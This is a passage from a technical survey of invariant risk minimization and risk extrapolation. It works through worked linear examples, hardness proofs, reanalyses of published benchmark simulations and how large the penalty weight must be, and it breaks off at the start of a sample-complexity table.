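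The one-feature version selects its extra solution over (0.80, 0) because the extra solution has a total training risk of 0.64 instead of 0.72. That solution puts more weight on X2 than ERM does, and does worse than ERM when X2 becomes misleading.

Comparing the predictions with the average of Y shows what the rescaling test misses. The extra solution predicts 0.96 when both inputs are 1, and 0.29 when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1:

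| Prediction | Average of Y, q = 0.2 | Average of Y, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The larger prediction is slightly too high and the smaller one is too low. Multiplying both by the same number cannot correct both errors, and in each environment the errors balance so that a factor of exactly 1 is best. A final predictor that adjusts each value separately would raise the smaller prediction from 0.29 to 0.38 in one environment and to 0.50 in the other. This representation therefore fails the original definition, which allows any final predictor.

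Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor invariant under the unrestricted definition is also invariant to rescaling, but that the reverse need not hold.

These extra solutions exist only if X1 differs from Y with probability below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, according to a formula from Léon Bottou, a co-author of the IRM paper. In the example that motivated IRM, this probability is 0.25, and q is 0.1 and 0.2 in training. Both versions then return 0.5·X1, which has a risk of 0.75 when q = 0.9, compared with 1.97 for ERM. IRM therefore works in its original example but fails in the variant where the invariant input is more reliable.

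Another reply is to strengthen the condition. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines IRMv1 with V-REx to address this problem. Equal risks require b = 0 or a = 1.25, whereas IRM's extra solutions have a = 0.625, so the two conditions together force b = 0. REx alone already returns (0.80, 0) here, because any predictor with a = 1.25 has a risk of at least 0.56. But the combination does not work in general, since the wrong weights satisfied both conditions in the regression with two effects and two environments.

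The unrestricted definition can also fail when several predictors satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which E[Y | X1] = 0.3·X1 and E[Y | X2] = 0.3·X2 always hold, but the spread of X2 varies. The risk of 0.3·X1 is always 0.94, while that of 0.3·X2 is 0.94 + 0.18θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, 0.3·X2 has the lower training risk and IRM selects it, even though its worst-case risk is 1, the same as predicting zero. This happens although the training data are sufficient to identify all the invariances.

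### Why Gaussian data behave differently

The two-bit failure cannot occur in a linear regression whose variables are jointly normal with mean zero. As noted for the example with changing k, if a linear prediction Ŷ is invariant to rescaling, the average of Y given Ŷ equals Ŷ at every value, so a non-linear final predictor cannot improve on Ŷ. The one-feature condition and the unrestricted definition therefore accept exactly the same weights for linear predictors in this setting.

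If the means are not zero, the average of Y given Ŷ is still a straight line, but it can have an intercept. Invariance to rescaling gives only one equation for both the slope and the intercept, so the line may differ between environments. Centring the variables in each environment avoids this problem but discards any information in the means.

Any unwanted IRM solution in a zero-mean Gaussian model is therefore fully invariant across the training environments, and only new environments can expose it. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. The cause and the target noise each have variance 0.5. The effect is X2 = k·Y + N2, where N2 has variance 1 and k is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other. A regression of Y on X2 alone has slope k/(k² + 1), which is 0.4 in both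 environments.

The effect alone thus gives an invariant predictor, 0.4·X2. Its risks are 0.8 and 0.2, while the causal weights have a risk of 0.5 in both environments, so the totals are equal and the IRM objective does not favour the causal weights. REx rejects 0.4·X2 because its risks differ. Invariant causal prediction, the subset-testing method described earlier, rejects X2 on its own for the same reason. IRM would also reject 0.4·X2 if there were an additional environment with k = 1, where the slope would be 0.5.

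New environments must also differ in a useful way. For example, if only the variance of the cause changes, the least-squares weights stay invariant across any number of environments. The problem in Gaussian regression is therefore too few informative environments, whereas in the two-bit model the one-feature condition itself is too weak.

### More than one invariant set

Methods that search over sets of inputs face another ambiguity, because more than one set can be invariant. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that any set containing all the causes of Y and none of its descendants (its effects, their effects and so on) is invariant. The proof assumes that no environment changes the equation for Y and that all noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. Once the causes are known, an input that is not a descendant of Y carries no further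 information about Y, so adding it to the set leaves the conditional distribution of Y unchanged.

Patel checked this in simulations with eight inputs, three of them causes. For sample sizes from 500 to 2,000, the invariance test accepted 92 to 100 per cent of the sets made up of the causes and one extra non-descendant. These rates come from only eight random models, but they agree with the theorem.

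In a linear model without hidden causes, this ambiguity does not affect the weights. The extra inputs, like the by-product of the cause in the previous section, are uncorrelated with the target noise. Least squares therefore gives each of them a coefficient of zero, provided no input is an exact linear combination of the others, so all the sets define the same predictor.

A hidden cause of Y can prevent recovery of the causal weights. Suppose Y = X1 + H + NY, where H is unobserved and independent of X1, and another input is Z = H + N3. Z is neither a cause nor a descendant of Y, but least squares gives it a positive weight because it is correlated with H. If the variances of H and N3 are the same in every environment, this weight is also invariant, so comparing environments cannot remove it.

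Smaller sets are a bigger problem than larger ones, because a set that omits a cause can be invariant and have weights that differ from the causal weights. Patel shows that the causes form the unique smallest invariant set if, for every set that includes a descendant of Y or omits a cause, the distribution of Y given that set changes between some environments. The environments must therefore disturb the causes as well as the effects.

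An example from Gu and colleagues shows what happens otherwise. It has two independent causes, an effect and an irrelevant input:

Y = 2·X1 + X2 + NY  
X3 = (g·Y + N3)/√5

Here g is 1/√3 in one environment and 1 in the other, X4 is pure noise, and every other variance is 1. The sets {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} are both invariant and give the weights (2, 1, 0, 0). But {X1} is also invariant, with weights (2, 0, 0, 0), because the distribution of X2 is the same in both environments. The empty set is invariant too, so choosing the smallest invariant set would select no variables.

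IRM avoids this problem by choosing the invariant predictor with the lowest risk. Every predictor that satisfies IRM's conditions and puts weight on X3 has a total risk of 6, while the causal weights have a total risk of 2, so IRM returns (2, 1, 0, 0). REx instead finds a predictor with weights of about (1.51, 0.76, 1.05, 0), which has a risk of 0.76 in both environments, compared with 1 for the causal weights. Equal risks in two environments are therefore not enough to identify the causes in this example, although a search over sets can identify them.

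### The cost of finding an invariant set

Even when the environments determine which inputs are causes, finding those inputs may take too long. Gu and colleagues consider two environments in which the exact covariances among the inputs, and between the inputs and Y, are known. They ask whether there is a non-empty set of inputs for which least squares gives the same non-zero weights in both environments.

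They prove that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the input size), then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The proof translates 3SAT, an NP-hard problem, into regression. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three statements. A statement is a logical variable or its negation, and a clause is satisfied when at least one of its statements is true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Seven of the eight truth patterns for three statements satisfy a clause, so Gu and colleagues turn n clauses into 7n inputs, one for each satisfying pattern of each clause, and add one input for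 counting.

In the first environment, all inputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1 and covariance 1 with Y. Least squares on any set therefore gives every input in it a weight of 1. In the second environment, two pattern inputs have covariance 1 if they belong to the same clause or contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. The covariances with Y ensure that weights of 1 solve the least-squares equations only for sets that contain the counting input and exactly n pattern inputs, no two of which have covariance 1. Such a set contains one pattern per clause, without contradiction, and so gives a solution to the 3SAT problem. Conversely, every solution gives an invariant set.

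Because this translation preserves the number of solutions, a randomised reduction shows that the problem remains hard even when there is at most one non-empty invariant set. Approximation is also hard, since finding weights whose predictions come within a relative squared error of 1/(20d) of an invariant solution would solve 3SAT. The problem remains hard if most inputs are uncorrelated with one another, or if the whole distribution of the residuals must match, as in invariant causal prediction.

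If P ≠ NP, the theorem implies that no polynomial-time procedure, including one that minimises a smooth penalty, can recover the invariant weights in every two-environment problem that determines them. This limits what IRM and REx can achieve, but it does not show that minimising their objectives is NP-hard, because they do not search over sets. The result concerns the worst case, but Gu and colleagues note that a variant of gradient descent for selecting invariant inputs performs well in practice, though it is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

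The problem becomes tractable if the causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. A regression of Y on a single cause then returns that cause's causal weight, because the other causes only add variation uncorrelated with it. The analyst can run one regression per input and discard the inputs whose slopes change between environments.

This shortcut still requires the weights to change for every set that includes an input correlated with the target noise. The earlier effect with k = 1/2 and k = 2 violates this requirement because its slope is 0.4 in both environments, so the screening would not remove it. When the causes are correlated, Gu and colleagues compare regressions on larger sets, up to a size the analyst chooses. Larger sets allow weaker assumptions about the causes but take more computation, and the search is exponential again if their size is not limited.

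## Simulations that compare estimated weights with the true ones

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the causal weights and can measure how far each estimate is from them. Simulations also include complications that the exact calculations left out, such as limited samples and several causes and effects at once. The four sets of experiments below all use versions of one benchmark from the 2019 IRM paper, so their results depend heavily on how that benchmark varies its environments.

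### Eight setups from one model

Arjovsky and colleagues extended their opening example to ten causes, ten effects and a ten-dimensional hidden variable H:

X1 = H·A + N1  
Y = X1·W + H·B + NY  
X2 = Y·K + H·C + N2

X1, X2 and H are vectors, and A, B, C, K and W are matrices of weights. Each environment has a number e, equal to 0.2, 2 or 5, which sets the standard deviation of some of the noise terms. Three choices with two options each give eight setups, named by their initials:

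| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | absent (F, fully observed) or present (P, partially observed) |
| Noise that changes with e | effect noise or target noise (O or E, discussed below) |
| Observed inputs | the variables themselves (U) or mixtures of them (S, scrambled) |

In the S setups, an orthogonal matrix mixes causes and effects, so that each observed input contains some of both.

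Arjovsky and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per environment, fitted IRMv1, and used the environment e = 5 to choose the penalty weight λ. They compared IRMv1 with ERM and invariant causal prediction, the subset-testing method of Peters and colleagues. For each method, they measured the mean squared error of the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. In the mixed setups, they undid the mixing before taking these measurements.

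They report that IRM estimated the weights on both causes and effects most accurately in all eight setups, with errors that were in most cases orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, so its errors were small on the effects and large on the causes.

The comparison with invariant causal prediction provides little evidence about how well that method works when its assumptions hold. The method requires stable target noise, no hidden common cause and unmixed inputs, and only one of the eight setups satisfies all three. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the other seven to include complications that their method, invariant risk minimisation, was meant to handle.

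### Which label means changing target noise

O stands for homoskedastic (constant) noise in Y and E for heteroskedastic (changing) noise, but the text of the IRM paper defines them the other way round. In O, the target noise has variance e² and the effect noise has variance 1, and in E these variances are swapped.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which repeats the benchmark, assigns the letters the other way round. In its results table, the noise in the effects varies in the O setups, and the noise in the target varies in the E setups. A public copy of the benchmark's code matches this, since its option for heteroskedastic noise multiplies the target noise by e and leaves the effect noise at 1. The results below also fit only this reading, because REx does well in the O setups and badly in the E setups.

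The definitions in the IRM paper therefore look like a mistake. Anyone who combined them with the later results would wrongly conclude that REx fails when the effect noise changes. From here on, O means changing effect noise and E means changing target noise.

(The terms cause a second confusion. In statistics, heteroskedastic noise usually means noise whose level depends on the value of the inputs. Krueger and colleagues use the word in that sense and call a change between environments "domain-heteroskedasticity".)

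The code also shows that the causes become more variable as e grows in both the O and E setups. The environments therefore never differ in only one variance, which matters a great deal for the results.

### The noise term that stays fixed

In each setup, one noise term has the same variance in every environment, and the standard deviations of all the others are proportional to e. The fixed term is the target noise in the O setups and the effect noise in the E setups. This explains most of the simulation results.

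Consider REx first, without hidden common causes. The prediction error is a weighted sum of the noise terms, so the risk has the form

R_e = e²·Q + (a constant),

where e²·Q is the part of the risk that comes from the changing terms. Since Q is a variance, it cannot be negative, and two environments have equal risks only if Q = 0. The error must then consist of the fixed term alone. When this is the target noise, the only such predictor is the causal one. When it is the effect noise, the solution is the anticausal predictor, which puts no weight on the causes and solves the effects' equations for Y. Two environments are enough to determine the answer in either case, however many inputs there are, provided K is invertible in the E setups.

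IRM requires E[Ŷ(Ŷ − Y)] = 0 in every environment. In the E setups, with a vector b of weights on the effects, this becomes

e²·Q′ + ‖b‖² = 0,

where Q′ does not depend on e and may be negative. Two different values of e force ‖b‖² to be zero, so IRM discards every effect. It then chooses the weights on the causes with the lowest risk, which are the causal weights if there is no hidden common cause. Counting equations for 20 inputs would have suggested more than 20 environments, but the benchmark's environments are special enough that two suffice.

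The O setups are harder for IRM. Suppose that W and K are identity matrices, as in the public copy of the code. The data then consist of p separate copies of the model with one cause and one effect, and the target is the sum of the p values of Y. Let a_j and b_j be the weights on the j-th cause and effect, let s_j = a_j + b_j, and let the causes have variance c·e². With two different values of e, IRM's conditions become

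Σ b_j(b_j − 1) = 0  
Σ [c·s_j(s_j − 1) + b_j²] = 0.

With p = 1 and c below 4, these equations leave only (1, 0) and (0, 0). With more pairs they allow many other predictors, because positive and negative terms can cancel in the sums. The risk term must then choose between them. Write δ for p − Σ s_j, which the second condition prevents from being negative, and ē² for the average of e² over the environments. Substituting the conditions into the average risk shows that it is at least

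p + c·δ·(ē² − 1 + δ/p).

The causal weights have δ = 0 and a risk of p. If ē² is at least 1, every other feasible predictor has a higher risk, so IRM recovers the causal weights. If ē² is below 1 and there are at least two pairs, some non-causal predictors have a lower risk, so IRM selects one of them. In the benchmark, ē² is 9.68 over all three environments and 2.02 without e = 5, so IRM recovers the causal weights in both cases.

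ERM also benefits from the large values of e in the O setups. With identity matrices, it puts a weight of 1/(1 + 9.68) ≈ 0.09 on each effect, which gives a squared error of only 0.009. In the E setups, the weight is 0.91 and the squared error is 0.82. The O setups are therefore an easy test for any method, even though every setup contains ten spurious inputs.

IRM's success in the E setups also depends on the variance of the causes rising with that of the target noise. If the cause in the one-cause, one-effect model instead keeps a variance of 25 while σY² takes the values 0.04, 4 and 25, IRM's solution is about (−0.04, 1). Its average risk is 1.04, compared with 9.68 for the causal weights. This is the failure described earlier for changes in target noise alone, and none of the eight setups includes it.

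### The rerun with REx

Krueger and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the same settings and seven trials, comparing IRM with two versions of REx. One version equalises the risks. The other first subtracts the variance of Y in each environment, to allow for different noise levels. The table gives the mean squared errors of the weights on the causes and on the effects:

| Setup | Weights | IRM | REx | REx, Var(Y) subtracted |
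|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOU | causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| FOU | effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| POU | causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| POU | effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| FEU | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| FEU | effects | 0.103 | 19.15 | 1.036 |

IRM and REx both estimate weights close to the causal ones when the effect noise changes. When the target noise changes, REx's error on the effects' weights is almost 190 times IRM's. Krueger and colleagues report that REx also performs poorly in PEU and PES, the corresponding setups with a hidden common cause.

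REx's small error of 0.039 on the causes in FEU may reflect small true weights rather than recovery of the causes. The exact solution gives the causes no weight, so its error should equal the average squared size of the true weights. This would be 1 with identity matrices, but the code also has an option that draws the entries of W and K from a normal distribution and divides them by the number of inputs. The average squared causal weight is then 0.05 with ten inputs in total and 0.025 with 20. The measured 0.039, with a margin of 0.009, fits a predictor that ignores the causes. Small random entries in K would also explain the error of 19.15, because solving X2 = Y·K + N2 for Y requires large weights when K is small. Both explanations are inferences, because Krueger and colleagues do not state the scale of the weights.

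IRM's error on the effects is also larger in FEU (0.103) than in FOU (0.001). The exact solution is causal in both setups, so the difference must come from limited data, a finite penalty or incomplete optimisation.

Subtracting the variance of Y worsens the estimates in FOU and POU, where plain REx works. As shown earlier, the causal weights have equal risks after the subtraction only if the variance of the causes is stable, and in this benchmark it grows with e². In FEU the subtraction reduces the error on the effects from 19.15 to about 1 but raises the error on the causes to 0.77.

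The mixed setups need some care. The table in the REx paper gives an error of exactly zero on the effects in the mixed setups, even for REx in FES, where its error on the causes is 7.76. A likely reason is that mixing leaves no input with a true weight of zero, so the scoring program has nothing to count as an effect. The figure for the causes would then be an average over all the weights. An orthogonal mixing matrix does not change the total squared error, so this average should be close to the average of the two errors in the matching unmixed setup:

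| | IRM | REx | REx, Var(Y) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOU, average of the two errors | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.12 |
| FOS, as reported | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.92 |
| FEU, average of the two errors | 0.054 | 9.60 | 0.90 |
| FES, as reported | 0.039 | 7.76 | 0.86 |

The figures are close enough to support this reading. In them, mixing also makes little difference to either method, because the objectives depend only on the predictions and a linear predictor can undo any rotation of the inputs.

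Hidden common causes also have little effect on the results. In theory they can prevent both methods from recovering the causal weights, but in this benchmark they are weak. The code draws the entries of A, B and C from a normal distribution and divides them by the number of inputs, and any false correlation between X1 and Y depends on the product of two of these small weights. With 20 inputs, the resulting bias in a regression on the causes alone is about 0.025 per weight, or 0.0006 after squaring. The P setups therefore show that IRM and REx tolerate slight confounding, but they do not test the stronger confounding of the earlier example with one hidden variable, where IRM discarded the cause.

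The REx paper has mixed results on image data. In a coloured-digit task where colour was the spurious feature, V-REx and IRM reached 68.7 and 66.9 per cent accuracy in the test environment, against 17.1 per cent for ERM. On four datasets from the DomainBed benchmark suite, however, the average accuracies of the three methods differed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

### The linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, proposed six small problems for testing new methods. Three of them had also written the IRM paper. Two of the problems are regressions. Example 1 has five causes and five effects, with random weights, and Example 1s is a version with rotated inputs. The causes and the target noise share a standard deviation σ, which differs between environments, while the effect noise always has variance 1. This is an E setup, as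 defined above.

Aubin and colleagues measured prediction error, not the error of the weights. In the test data they shuffled the values of the effects between data points, so the effects carried no information about Y and any weight on them added to the error. Their reference was an oracle, a regression trained on data in which the effects were already shuffled. Besides ERM and IRMv1, they tested inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and AND-mask, which changes a weight only when the gradients of most environments agree on the direction.

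For each method they tried 20 random settings, trained each for 10,000 steps on 10,000 samples per environment, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The mean squared test errors with three environments were:

| | Oracle | IRMv1 | AND-mask | ERM | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, E0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 4.47 |
| Example 1, E1 | 11.27 | 11.98 | 11.39 | 14.25 | 18.46 |
| Example 1, E2 | 19.93 | 21.27 | 20.28 | 24.22 | 29.48 |
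| Example 1s, E0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.61 | 4.55 |
| Example 1s, E1 | 11.24 | 11.92 | 12.13 | 14.23 | 18.68 |
| Example 1s, E2 | 20.06 | 21.08 | 21.52 | 24.14 | 29.81 |

The three environments look very different mainly because their target noise differs. The oracle's errors equal 5σ² for σ = 0.1, 1.5 and 2, as expected if the target is the sum of five noisy values. The paper lists 0.1, 1.5 and 2 as variances and divides the sum by five, which would give oracle errors of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4. The experiments evidently used the values as standard deviations and did not divide the sum. ERM's error is over 30 times the oracle's in E0 and only about 20 per cent higher in E2, but the absolute difference is larger in E2.

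E0 gives the most information about the weights. Shuffled effects are independent of everything else, and each contains noise of variance 1, so the excess over the oracle is at least the sum of the squared weights on the effects. For IRMv1, this sum over the five effects averages at most about 0.15, or a typical weight below 0.18. For ERM, the bound on the sum is 1.57. E0 gives much less information about the weights on the causes, because the causes have a variance of only 0.01 there.

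Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on validation data in which the effects were not shuffled. This favours settings that rely on the effects, which for IRMv1 means a small penalty. IRMv1 still came close to the oracle, a better result than this tuning rule would suggest.

They also varied the numbers of environments and effects. With five effects and between two and ten environments, IRMv1 and AND-mask stayed close to the oracle on both regressions. With three environments, neither method got worse as the number of effects grew, whereas IGA failed with even one effect. The result for IRMv1 follows from the condition e²·Q′ + ‖b‖² = 0, with σ in place of e. Two values of σ remove every effect at once, so additional effects do not require additional environments.

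In Example 3, a classification problem, the spurious features have a different random mean in each environment, much as in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With five spurious features, IRMv1 did no better than guessing when it had three environments, and approached the best possible error only with about six. This agrees with the theorem requiring more environments than spurious features. The requirement doesn't apply to the regressions because a single number, σ, controls all the changes between environments while the weights stay the same.

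Aubin and colleagues did not run REx. In Example 1, the effect noise is the noise term that stays fixed across environments, so the equal-risk solution is anticausal, and REx with a large penalty should do badly.

### The Delft comparison

Hofland (2022), in *Understanding Risk Extrapolation (REx) and when it finds Invariant Relationships*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured the weight errors of ERM, IRM and REx in four models. Each has five causes and five other inputs:

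- Under covariate shift, the other inputs have no connection to Y, and only the variances of the inputs change.
- Under confounded shift, a hidden variable influences Y and all the inputs.
- Under anti-causal shift, the other inputs are effects of Y, with a coefficient of 1.
- Hybrid shift combines the hidden variable with the effects.

The training environments had e = 0.2 and e = 2, and the test environment had e = 5. Hofland trained IRM and REx for 50,000 steps, chose each method's penalty by its error in the test environment, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. As he acknowledges, choosing the penalty this way shows the best the methods can achieve, but an analyst without test data could not do the same.

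With 2,000 samples per environment, the mean squared errors over all ten weights were:

| | Covariate | Confounded | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0089 | 0.0142 |
| IRM | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0073 |
| REx | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |

Under covariate shift, all three methods have the same exact solution, because the causal weights are also the least-squares weights. Confounded shift barely changes that solution, because the hidden variable is as weak as in Arjovsky's benchmark. Only the settings in the last two columns test whether a method can discard features that are effects of the outcome.

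Hofland describes training every method on the first two environments only, but ERM's errors are small enough to suggest that it also learned from the test environment, e = 5. Under anti-causal shift, least squares on e = 0.2 and e = 2 would put a weight of 1/(1 + 2.02) ≈ 0.33 on each effect, a squared error of 0.11. With e = 5 included, the weight is 0.094 and the squared error 0.0088, almost exactly Hofland's figure. The errors in the covariate column are also consistent with this explanation. The sampling error of least squares is inversely proportional to the total variation in the inputs, which increases by a factor of 7.2 when e = 5 is added, and ERM's error in that column is six to eight times smaller than those of IRM and REx at every sample size.

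Hofland's thesis finds that ERM has the lowest errors in small samples, and attributes this partly to the fact that the REx penalty could not be set to zero. But he did include zero among the penalty values for IRM, and its errors under covariate shift were nearly the same as those of REx. The extra data are a better explanation for ERM's lower errors. Under anti-causal shift, ERM should have had an error of 0.11. The REx error is about 17 times smaller than that, and the IRM error about 100 times smaller.

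Hofland also concludes that REx does better than the other methods under the more complex shifts. The evidence for this is weak. Under hybrid shift with 2,000 samples, REx's error is 0.0022 lower than IRM's, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. With 1,000 samples it is 0.0044 lower, or about 2.2 standard errors, but with 200 or 500 samples IRM has the lower error. Under anti-causal shift, IRM's error is clearly lower, at 0.0011 against 0.0065 for REx. Hofland attributes these differences to the kind of robustness each method is designed to achieve. In the exact anti-causal model, however, both methods return the causal weights, so the gap must come from finite data, the choice of penalty or the optimisation.

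More basically, the design favours REx because the noise added directly to Y has the same variance in every environment in all four models, as REx requires. Hofland describes this as keeping the distribution of Y fixed, but Y still becomes more variable as e increases because its causes do. If the variance of the effect noise had been fixed instead, REx would have approached the anticausal weights, as it did in FEU. Hofland expects IRM to outperform REx when the target noise changes across environments and leaves that comparison to future work.

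### Adding environments and moving them apart

In two further experiments, Hofland kept 1,000 samples per environment and changed the environments. In the first, he added up to five environments with values of e between 0.2 and 2. REx's errors changed little, but those of ERM and IRM grew under anti-causal and hybrid shift.

The equations predict this result for REx. The risk is linear in e², so a predictor with equal risks at 0.2 and 2 has the same risk at every value in between, and the new environments add no information. For ERM, the new environments lower the average effect noise, which makes the effects look more reliable. With two of these environments added and e = 5 in the training data, the weight on each effect rises from 0.09 to 0.14. IRM's conditions are also linear in e², and ē² stays above 1 in the anti-causal model, so IRM's exact solution remains causal. Its growing errors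 must have another source, possibly a risk term that pulls the weights harder towards the effects while the penalty is finite.

In the second experiment, Hofland kept one environment at e = 0.2 and moved the other from 0.2 up to 2. REx became more accurate as the distance between them grew, and under anti-causal and hybrid shift it improved faster than IRM. With unlimited data, any distance above zero would be enough for REx in the anti-causal model. But a small distance produces only a small difference in risk to penalise, and sampling error can hide that difference.

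IRM has an additional difficulty at short distances. As calculated above, its exact solution in the anti-causal model is causal only if ē², the average of e², is at least 1, so the second environment here must have e of 1.4 or more. If it has e = 1.2, ē² is 0.74, and the feasible predictors with the lowest risk have an average squared error of about 0.11 on the effects and 0.16 on the causes. More data would not remove these errors. Hofland notes that IRM's errors on the two groups of inputs differ in this experiment, while REx's do not, which is consistent with the calculation.

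*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) argues that limited diversity among training environments is one reason the IRMv1 penalty falls short. It proposes two penalties that add artificially extrapolated distributions to the training environments. In its experiments, which include synthetic structural equation models, the new penalties consistently outperform earlier variants of IRM in accuracy and calibration. Both measure the quality of predictions, so a gain in either does not establish that the estimated weights are closer to the causal ones.

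## Finite data, finite penalties and the search for a minimum

In practice λ is finite, the risks are estimates from a sample, and a numerical search has to find the minimum. Each of these can prevent a method from recovering the causal weights even when its exact solution is causal. The opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues shows how large the errors can be. Both σ1² and σY² are 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, σ2² is 1, and IRM's exact solution is (1, 0).

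### How large the penalty weight has to be

The total risk in this example is 1.875 at the ERM weights (0.0625, 0.9375) and 30 at the causal weights. The IRMv1 penalty, summed over the environments, is 0.687 at the ERM weights and zero at the causal weights. The ERM weights therefore have the lower objective when 1.875 + 0.687λ < 30, or when λ is below about 41.

Passing this threshold does not make (1, 0) the minimum. At λ = 41 both sets of weights have an objective of 30, but the weights (0.61, 0.58) have an objective of 10.7. No finite λ makes (1, 0) the minimum, because the penalty has zero slope there while the risk still falls as b increases.

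To find the remaining error, write t for the common value of σ1² and σY², and let P = (a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1). The derivative in IRMv1 is 2(tP + b²), so the summed penalty is

4[(10P + b²)² + (20P + b²)²] = 4(500P² + 60Pb² + 2b⁴).

For a fixed b, changing a changes P. The best choice is P = −0.06b², which reduces the penalty to 0.8b⁴. Near (1, 0) this requires only a small change in a, of about 2b², and the total risk is then roughly 30 − 60b + 62b². The objective becomes

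30 − 60b + 62b² + 0.8λb⁴.

Ignoring the term 62b² and setting the derivative to zero gives

b ≈ (18.75/λ)^(1/3).

Halving the weight on the effect therefore takes eight times the penalty weight. With the 62b² term included, b = 0.1 requires λ of about 15,000. Minimising the full objective gives the following weights:

| λ | Minimum (a, b) | Cube-root estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | – |
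| 41 | (0.61, 0.58) | 0.77 |
| 100 | (0.74, 0.46) | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | (0.92, 0.23) | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | (0.98, 0.12) | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | (0.99, 0.06) | 0.06 |

Arjovsky and colleagues note that the penalised solutions approach the IRM solutions as λ goes to infinity, and the table shows how slow this convergence can be.

The cube root appears because a small b changes IRM's condition only through b², so the penalty grows as b⁴. In other sets of environments, b can have a first-order effect. For a small step δ away from the causal weights v*, half the derivative in environment e changes by approximately δ·(S_e v* − c_e), in the notation of the recovery theorems. In Arjovsky's example this vector is (t, 0), so b has no first-order effect. If σY² is instead 1 in one environment and 9 in the other, and the other variances are 1, the vectors are (1, 0) and (1, −8). The penalty then grows as b²,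 and b shrinks as 0.08/λ. A penalty weight of 10 brings b below 0.01.

### The same law for V-REx

V-REx follows a cube-root law when only the effect noise changes. Take the earlier case in which σ2² is 1 and 9, and the other variances are 1. The risks differ by 8b², so the V-REx penalty is λ(8b²)²/4 = 16λb⁴. The best a for a given b is 1 − b, which leaves

2 − 4b + 12b² + 16λb⁴.

For large λ, the minimum is at b ≈ (1/(16λ))^(1/3). Reducing b to 0.1 takes a λ of 25, but reducing it to 0.01 takes almost 59,000.

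If the effect noise variance differs by Δ between two environments, b is approximately (4σY²/(λΔ²))^(1/3). A change in variance from 1 to 1.01 was as good as a change from 1 to 9 when the penalty was unlimited, but with a finite penalty it needs a λ of about 32 million to bring b down to 0.1.

MM-REx converges faster than V-REx as the penalty grows because it does not square the gap between the risks. In the earlier worked case, its weight on the effect was 10/(12 + α), so once α is large, multiplying the penalty by ten cuts the error to about a tenth. V-REx needs a thousand times the penalty for the same improvement.

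The effect of λ also depends on the units of measurement. If an analyst records Y and all the inputs in centimetres instead of metres, the risks grow by a factor of 100², but the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties grow by 100⁴. The same λ then weights the penalty 10,000 times as strongly relative to the risk, so a value that worked on one data set is little guide to the right value for another unless both use the same scale.

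### Why a larger penalty cannot replace data

With finite samples, raising λ indefinitely does not work either. Suppose a single cause with variance 1 has a true slope of 1, and regressions in two samples give slopes of 1.02 and 0.97. Only a weight of zero satisfies IRM's condition in both samples. Above a λ of about 400, the zero predictor has the lowest IRMv1 objective, even though the cause is the only input. The same problem arises with several inputs if there are more environments than inputs, because the sample conditions then usually have no exact solution except v = 0.

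In Arjovsky's example the effect of sampling error is severe. At the causal weights, half the sample derivative is a random error η with standard deviation t/√n, where n is the number of data points per environment. Setting both sample derivatives to zero near (1, 0) gives

b² ≈ η₂₀ − 2η₁₀,

where the subscripts give the value of t. The right-hand side has a standard deviation of about 28/√n. When it is one standard deviation above zero, an unlimited penalty leaves b at about 0.53 with 10,000 data points per environment and 0.17 with a million. When it is negative, no nearby weights satisfy both conditions, and a large λ leads to the zero predictor. With 1,000 data points and a deviation of one standard deviation, this happens at a λ of roughly 60, far below the 15,000 needed to bring b down to 0.1.

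The simulations described earlier gave small errors with only 1,000 points per environment because their environments differ much more. If t is 0.04 and 4 instead of 10 and 20, the standard deviation of the estimate of b² is about 0.06/√n, so with 1,000 points b is off by about 0.04.

For V-REx with effect noise of 1 and 9, the sampling error in the difference between the risks has a standard deviation of about 2/√n at the causal weights. Setting this equal to 8b² gives a typical b of 0.09 for 1,000 points. If the effect noise changes only from 1 to 1.01, reducing b to 0.1 takes about 400 million points per environment. This is consistent with Hofland's finding that REx became more accurate as the environments became more different.

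### Sample complexity of ERM and IRM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, derived general bounds on the number of data points that ERM and IRM need. Instead of adding the penalty to the risk, they limited its size and chose the predictor with the lowest estimated risk among the candidates whose estimated penalty is at most ε.

In the table, h is the number of candidate predictors, ν is the permitted excess risk, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The constants L and L′ bound the loss and its derivative.

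| Setting | Enough data for ERM | Enough data for IRM |
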